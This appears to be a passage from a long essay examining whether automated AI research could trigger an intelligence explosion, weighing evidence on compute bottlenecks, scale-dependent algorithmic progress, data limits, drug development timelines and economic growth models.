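Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company responds to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. On this reasoning they estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

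But the companies' models also grew enormously. An experiment large enough to be useful for studying a 2016 model might be too small for a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The new estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

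The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In the second estimate, the assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, even though Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of changing it.

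Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict the results in a large model, automated researchers can run a great many of them. If those predictions are often wrong, researchers will need larger experiments, and the supply of chips will limit how fast they make progress.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Past algorithmic progress suggests that tests on small models can miss large gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the improvement in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues had measured as a factor of about 22,000. They trained small language models with and without well-known innovations, such as newer ways of adjusting the model during training, and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most saved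 less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, made the small models only 7.9 times as efficient.

The likely explanation is that some innovations save more computing power as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier kind of neural network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. Extending this trend to 2023 levels of computing power gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale.

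Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, 88% of which, measured in logarithms, depended on scale. Ho and colleagues had left scale-dependent changes out of their main model because their data suggested the effect was very small. The newer study supports its answer with experiments, but the largest models it trained had about 29 million parameters, far smaller than those it draws conclusions about. Small errors in the measured trend could greatly change a figure such as 352.

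If the finding holds, it weakens the case that software could improve itself on fixed hardware. The historical pace of algorithmic progress may have depended on companies buying more computing power every year. In that case, forecasting the same pace without those purchases would be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at very small scales, algorithms improved only about twentyfold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

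However, a gain that needs a large amount of computing power doesn't necessarily need a growing amount. A company that had 2023's computers but still used LSTMs could have switched to Transformers and got the full 352-fold gain without buying more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch index, notes that when progress depends on scale, the same innovation can add more capability to a large fixed computing budget than to a small one. Today's data centres may already be big enough for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

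Finding better architectures is the harder problem. An architecture that excels at full size may look ordinary, or even worse than the old one, in a small test. In that case, researchers have to use a lot of computing power to test each promising idea, which makes experiments more likely to be the bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Companies expected to have more computing power each year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or machines might instead look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

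### Ways around the shortage

Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs and limits on experiments would slow a software intelligence explosion, but argue that one could still happen. Their main reason is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same hardware.

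The argument works if old models remain good enough to learn from. But companies usually use efficiency gains to make their best models better, rather than to train the same model with less computing power. If researchers need to test ideas on the newest models, each experiment uses as much computing power as before. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second estimate, so in that estimate better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments.

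Automated researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could check code for mistakes before using thousands of chips, stop hopeless runs early, and spend longer deciding which test would be most informative. In interviews for the forecasting project AI 2027, AI researchers thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly, which suggests there is some room for such savings. If they are right, computing power was not yet a severe bottleneck for human researchers. It would limit a workforce 900 times as large more, since each researcher would get a much smaller share.

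Spending more on AI labour hasn't worked well so far. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues report, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than people's did. The apple-picking model predicts this for agents that can reach only the easier improvements.

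Training time is a separate obstacle. If every new model takes three months to train, a better research method can't produce better AI researchers until those three months are over. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, but each new model would then improve less. Davidson and Houlden also simulated this tradeoff and found that software could still plausibly bring more than three years of progress in one year.

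### Running out of data

Data could also become a bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better ways of choosing which web pages to train on. Removing bad pages helps a lot the first time but can't be repeated indefinitely.

Measurements of data's importance vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments themselves but cite a large comparison in which one carefully filtered dataset made training about 10 times as efficient, while most older collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of each other. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. Progress of that kind would make a data shortage less likely.

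AI systems can make some of the training data for their successors, such as programming exercises with automatic tests or mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect data for the later stages of training to be easier to automate than the supply of good text for pretraining. But AI systems can't get reliable data on how patients responded to a treatment, or which office software people still liked after a year, without waiting for those things to happen.

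Progress might accelerate only where answers are quick to check. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities needed to improve algorithms "narrow" capabilities, and those that produce value in the wider economy "broad" ones. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency depends only on narrow capabilities. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving little at, for example, managing a building project.

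### How long acceleration could last

From outside, fast progress can be hard to distinguish from self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates them with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how much a small improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

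In his model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. A rich company can therefore improve its models very quickly even while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Feedback can also pass the threshold before anyone notices, because it grows slowly at first. So how fast a company's benchmark scores rise is poor evidence of which side of the threshold it is on.

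The time needed to develop each new model limits how fast the feedback can grow. If each generation multiplies the effect of a small improvement by 1.5 and takes six months to develop, that effect can grow by at most about 1.5 times every six months, however many researchers are at work. For an explosion to happen within days, each generation would also have to take days or less.

Burtsev also shows that an industry can pass the threshold even when none of its companies has done so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements through publications, departing staff or shared tools. The combined number is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between the laboratories. Measurements inside one company could miss this growth.

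Any acceleration would probably end when the improvements that AI is good at finding run short. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". For example, if a training run uses only half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other parts of the process then limit progress, as Amdahl's law describes.

A new architecture could start another spurt of improvements, as the Transformer did. Estimates of how much room for improvement is left are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden reason that training a system able to automate AI research might use about 10,000 times as much computing power as a human needs to learn. They then add gains from better data and from learning methods better than the brain's. Their lowest total, a millionfold gain in efficiency, equals about six years of progress at the recent pace, and their highest equals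 sixteen.

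## How far automated software would carry technology as a whole

Even if software became a million times as efficient, somebody would still have to build aircraft and test medicines. Premise 6 is that enough of technology depends on software that machines able to program could automate technological progress as a whole. This depends on how much improving algorithms helps with the work computers do, and on how much of technology consists of such work.

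### Algorithmic progress outside AI

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records from fields such as board games, the factoring of large numbers and physics simulation, and found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and faster computers seem to explain about half of that, though the data are noisy.

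These are probably favourable examples. Grace warns that people tend to notice fields that have improved quickly, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. She also had little information on how much work went into each field, so her data can't show how much faster progress would have been with a thousand times as many programmers.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, avoided part of the selection problem by starting from 57 textbooks. They listed 113 problems that the textbooks treated as important, such as sorting a list, and traced the best known method for each through the research literature. About half had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had gone from methods impractical on all but tiny problems to methods practical on large ones, a change that no amount of new hardware could have achieved.

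The results depend heavily on the size of the problem, because a better method usually saves a larger share of the work when there is more data.

| Number of items in the problem | Median improvement a year | Share of problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Some of the algorithms that stopped improving can't get much better. Mathematicians have proved the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list by comparing its items, and existing methods come close to it. Machines that can program would face the same limit.

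Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and judged them by their worst-case performance. This leaves out approximate methods, including neural networks, and improvements that help in practice but not in the worst case. Both omissions matter for optimisation solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints, for example to assign an airline's aircraft to routes.

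*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared twenty-year-old solvers with modern ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs, in which every quantity can vary continuously, and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to send. Better software therefore contributed more than better hardware to the speedup on mixed-integer programs, but less on linear programs.

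The figure of 50 leaves out problems that the old solvers could not finish. In one set of tests, the new solvers solved 149 problems that none of the old ones could finish in 24 hours. But companies had tuned the new solvers on well-known test problems, which makes them look better than they are.

Estimates of how much mixed-integer solvers have sped up depend heavily on how the speedup is measured. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) includes a benchmark on which these solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a factor of nearly 700,000. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 amounts to one doubling about every 40 months. They also cite a comparison in which the 2007 version of one solver was only 68 times faster than the 1991 version, but the 1991 version finished just 15% of the problems before the time limit, so the comparison doesn't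 show how long it would have taken on the rest. All of these figures come from a field that improved unusually fast, so they are weak evidence about software in general.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* recounts another test, of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, which engineers use to check chip designs. Programs from 2019 running on hardware from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Over those two decades, better software therefore improved results about as much as better hardware did.

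Machines can already do some of this work. *MILP-Evo* (2026) describes a system that writes and tests its own rules for guiding a mixed-integer solver. The system matched or beat most of its competitors on four families of problems, but its gains were clear on only one family.

### When faster computing buys less

A better algorithm is worth only as much to its users as the equivalent increase in computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) measured the effect of computing power on progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Growth in computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, but steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

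Suppose that ten times as much computing makes weather forecasts useful for half a day longer. A program that ran a thousand times as fast would then add a day and a half, which is valuable but far from a thousandfold improvement. If this pattern is common, automated programmers could improve software enormously and still improve forecasts, oil surveys and aircraft wings only gradually.

### From idea to use

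To bring a new kind of battery into use, engineers first choose the materials and the shape of the cell. This is mostly intellectual work, and software could eventually do nearly all of it. Engineers can simulate the cell before building it, but the simulation includes only the chemistry someone put into it, and batteries often fail because of side reactions nobody expected.

To test a new battery, somebody has to make cells and charge them thousands of times. Software can reduce the number of cells needed by choosing the most informative tests and interpreting the results, but it can't speed up a slow reaction. A program can also plan the production line and run the machines, but manufacturing still requires a factory and lithium. Before the battery goes on sale, a regulator may want to see what happens when one catches fire. Car makers then have to redesign their cars around it, and most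 drivers will wait until they need a new car.

Software could therefore replace most of the design work, shorten the testing and help a little with everything else. The total time saved depends on how long each stage takes, and there are reasonable figures on these lengths for medicines.

### The time it takes to develop a medicine

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage of developing a drug.

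| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the chosen target | 1.0 |
| Developing it into a promising candidate | 1.5 |
| Refining the candidate | 2.0 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial, for signs that the drug works | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial, for proof in many patients | 2.5 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

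If all computation and design became instantaneous, and the first three stages consisted of nothing else, development would take 9 years instead of 13.5, a saving of one third. The real saving would be smaller, because chemists spend much of those stages making compounds and testing them on cells. If laboratory work takes up half the time in those stages, instantaneous design would save 2.25 years, or 17%.

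Software could do more good by choosing better drugs. By the Lilly team's figures, only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, at 34%. If better design doubled that to 68%, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would still take years to test.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that most of the development time can come after the design is finished, and that people can shorten much of it. The company and its government partners settled on the design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Faster design would have saved almost nothing. Development still took far less time than usual for a vaccine, partly because governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine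 worked, and the trial stages overlapped. The virus was also spreading so quickly that enough people in the trial caught it to give an early answer. A trial of a drug meant to slow dementia over ten years couldn't give an answer that early.

### AI-designed drugs and robotic laboratories

In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule, which it said took about 18 months, compared with four and a half years in the Lilly figures. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

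This is evidence from patients, which most claims about AI-designed drugs lack. But the trial mainly tested safety, and it had so few patients that a larger study could find a much smaller difference. AI had also shortened the part of the process that was easiest to shorten.

Robotic laboratories are meant to speed up the experiments themselves. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that it hadn't made any new materials. They thought the software had often misread the patterns, and that many of the supposedly new compounds were known ones with their atoms arranged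 less regularly. The robots had also tested only whether each powder was the intended compound, not whether it was useful.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using GPT-5 to cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over several rounds. The experiments were small and cheap, and an instrument could read the results soon afterwards, so they were about as similar to software tests as biology experiments can be. The result covered only one protein, and people still had to look after the equipment and supplies.

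Robots can remove the shortage of manual labour, and they can work all night. They help much less when the process under study is itself slow, such as the growth of a tumour or the corrosion of a pipe.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, similarly argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a self-improving AI would need better hardware as well as better code, and would have to test itself in the real world.

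Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, but the supply of chips is growing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI can help design chips or earn the money to buy them, then better software can lead to more and better chips, so hardware no longer sets a fixed limit on software progress.

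Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it improves chip technology, and in the third, it helps produce more chips, which run more AI. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, 65% and 80% respectively, based on judgement rather than measurement. The estimates are higher for the more physical loops, whose work machines are learning to do later. Making chips takes factories, mines and power stations, so the third loop would probably run much more slowly than the software loop, even if it is the most likely to sustain acceleration.

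### Feedback between software, hardware and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. Better software and better chips make AI workers more plentiful. AI workers help with research in every sector and raise economic output, some of which pays for more chips and more research. But ideas in each sector get harder to find, which slows progress. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps speeding up, if the loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns.

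To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI does all of the research on software and a tenth of the research on chips. If research effort rises by 1%, software eventually becomes 0.8% more efficient, which is too little for software to sustain acceleration alone. The same increase in effort makes chips 4% better. The figure for chips is higher because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research than elsewhere.

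If the AI workforce grows by 1%, software research effort also grows by 1%, and software improves by 0.8%. Chip research effort grows by only 0.1%, because people do nine-tenths of that work, but this still makes chips 0.4% better. Together the two improvements enlarge the AI workforce by another 1.2%, which is more than the original 1%, so the next round is bigger again. With software improvements alone, successive rounds would add 0.8%, 0.64% and 0.51%, and the effect would die away.

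The condition in this example is

f_s r_s + f_h r_h > 1,

where f is the share of research that AI does in each sector, r is the percentage improvement from 1% more research effort, and s and h stand for software and hardware. Here the left side is 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2. The loop through the economy adds to this. If a 1% larger AI workforce raised output by 0.1%, and companies always spent the same share of output on chips, the total would be about 1.3.

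The full model also includes the rest of the economy. If AI automated 8% of tasks in every sector, long-run growth would double, and at 13% it would become explosive. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

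The infinity should not be taken literally, and neither should the one in Solomonoff's 1985 equations. Davidson and colleagues also point out that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to show much acceleration. Korinek, one of the four, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research before he joined.

### Weak links

The 13% threshold depends on the basic model's assumption that plenty of work on one task can always make up, at least in part, for a shortage of work on another. Under that assumption, a hundred times as much AI labour on 13% of tasks would multiply output by 100^0.13, or about 1.8, and still more AI labour would raise it further.

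Charles Jones, who devised the standard model of research that gets harder, thinks this picture is wrong because production is more like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. A hospital with perfect scheduling software and no nurses can't treat anyone. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output follows Amdahl's law, with each task's share of the work measured by its initial share of costs. A hundredfold increase in tasks that make up 13% of the work then raises output by slightly less than 15%, and even an unlimited increase adds almost nothing more. So the same amount of automation that causes an explosion in the other version of the model causes a modest, one-off gain in this one.

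History partly supports Jones. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or more than ten-billion-fold in total, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). Yet income per person in the United States kept growing at roughly 2% a year, much as it had before. As computing became nearly free, economic growth came to depend on other inputs.

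Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks are important. They cite a recent paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which finds that extra AI workers add less and less as their numbers grow, so the growth they cause trails off. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth need not trail off if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, output can grow by at most a factor of 1.15 when machines do 13% of the work, 2 when they do half, and 10 when they do nine-tenths, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks that machines learn to do.

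So the disagreement is largely about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Cheap AI increases the incentive to automate them, since a company whose research is held up by one human step will pay a lot to automate it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But the incentive doesn't guarantee a solution, and companies still don't have a robot that can do a plumber's job, though they have wanted one for a long time.

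### Research or everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and relatively little from research and development. Far more people work in ordinary jobs than in laboratories, and economies also grow by accumulating machines and buildings. Erdil and Barnett add that researchers do many different things, including physical work, so an AI that could fully replace them could probably do most other people's jobs too. They then helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work in general, so they have a stake in this view.

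Trammell and Korinek's survey of the economics partly supports this. If machines could do all of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research alone might not have that effect, though it would speed up the change.

This is a problem for an argument that starts from programming, because it suggests that the largest effects come from machines that can build and repair other machines, which a coding agent can't do. Davidson and colleagues find that a hardware-research task counts for ten times as much as a production task, but this doesn't contradict the point, because there are far more than ten times as many production tasks. Erdil and Barnett may well be right about where the money will come from in the next decade, but it is hard to judge the value of research by its present share of the economy, since one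 good idea can be used everywhere and for a very long time.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the whole process to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, AI matters about as much as the internet or the smartphone.

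AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can start using a new model on the day of its release, without rewiring a building. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that while trying a tool is easy, relying on it where mistakes are dangerous is hard. A hospital, for example, has to find out when the model fails, decide who is responsible, and retrain its staff. New companies can avoid some of this work by organising themselves around AI from the start, which may be the best reason to expect a shorter delay than electricity had.

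Slow adoption also holds back invention, since engineers learn a lot from seeing their products in use. Boeing could design its next aircraft much faster with AI, but it would still learn about metal fatigue only as fast as airlines flew the planes. This applies less to AI research, whose main customers are the AI companies themselves.

### Removing the physical limits in turn

Those who expect rapid progress usually accept that the physical world is slower than software, but argue that automated researchers would work on that problem too. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who concedes that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine or law. But once AI can automate AI research, he writes, "that's enough", because the automated engineers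 would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks".

The first step would be better robots. Much of what robots lack is software, since people can already do delicate work by remotely controlling robot arms that no program can operate as well. If automated researchers solved that problem, robots could run laboratories and build factories, including factories for robots. The next step would be better simulation, which would reduce the number of experiments needed. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has already done this for one problem by predicting a protein's shape from its genetic sequence in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months.

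AlphaFold is the best precedent for this argument, but it had to learn from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. Nobody has comparable data on how drugs behave in the human body, and collecting it means giving drugs to people and waiting. Better software could learn more from each patient, for instance by finding a blood test that predicts the result of a long trial. Somebody would still have to run some long trials to show that the test is reliable.

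Robots face a similar delay. Software can spread to every computer in the world in a day, while each robot needs motors, metal and a factory. If robots could double their number every year, a thousand would become a million in about ten years, which is very fast for heavy industry but slow compared with copying a program. The argument that physical limits would fall in turn is therefore plausible over decades, but the claim that this would happen "quickly", a word Aschenbrenner also uses, needs evidence about robots and experiments that progress in programming can't provide.

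### Limits that people choose

Some delays exist because people want them. The Lilly figures include a year and a half for approval and launch, which a government could shorten by changing the law. It could also abolish the trials, though not the time a tumour takes to grow back. Most governments wouldn't abolish them, because patients would then discover which drugs were harmful by taking them. A large increase in AI-designed drugs might make regulators work faster or more cautiously.

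Software needs few permits, but the computers that run it need land, water and a lot of electricity. Data Center Watch, a group that follows the subject, counted $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained about electricity bills, noise and water use. Most of these projects were delayed rather than stopped, and a company that one county turns away can often build in another, so opposition has so far hindered construction more than it has prevented it. That could change if whole states or countries limited construction, and the case for continued acceleration through hardware depends on their not doing so.
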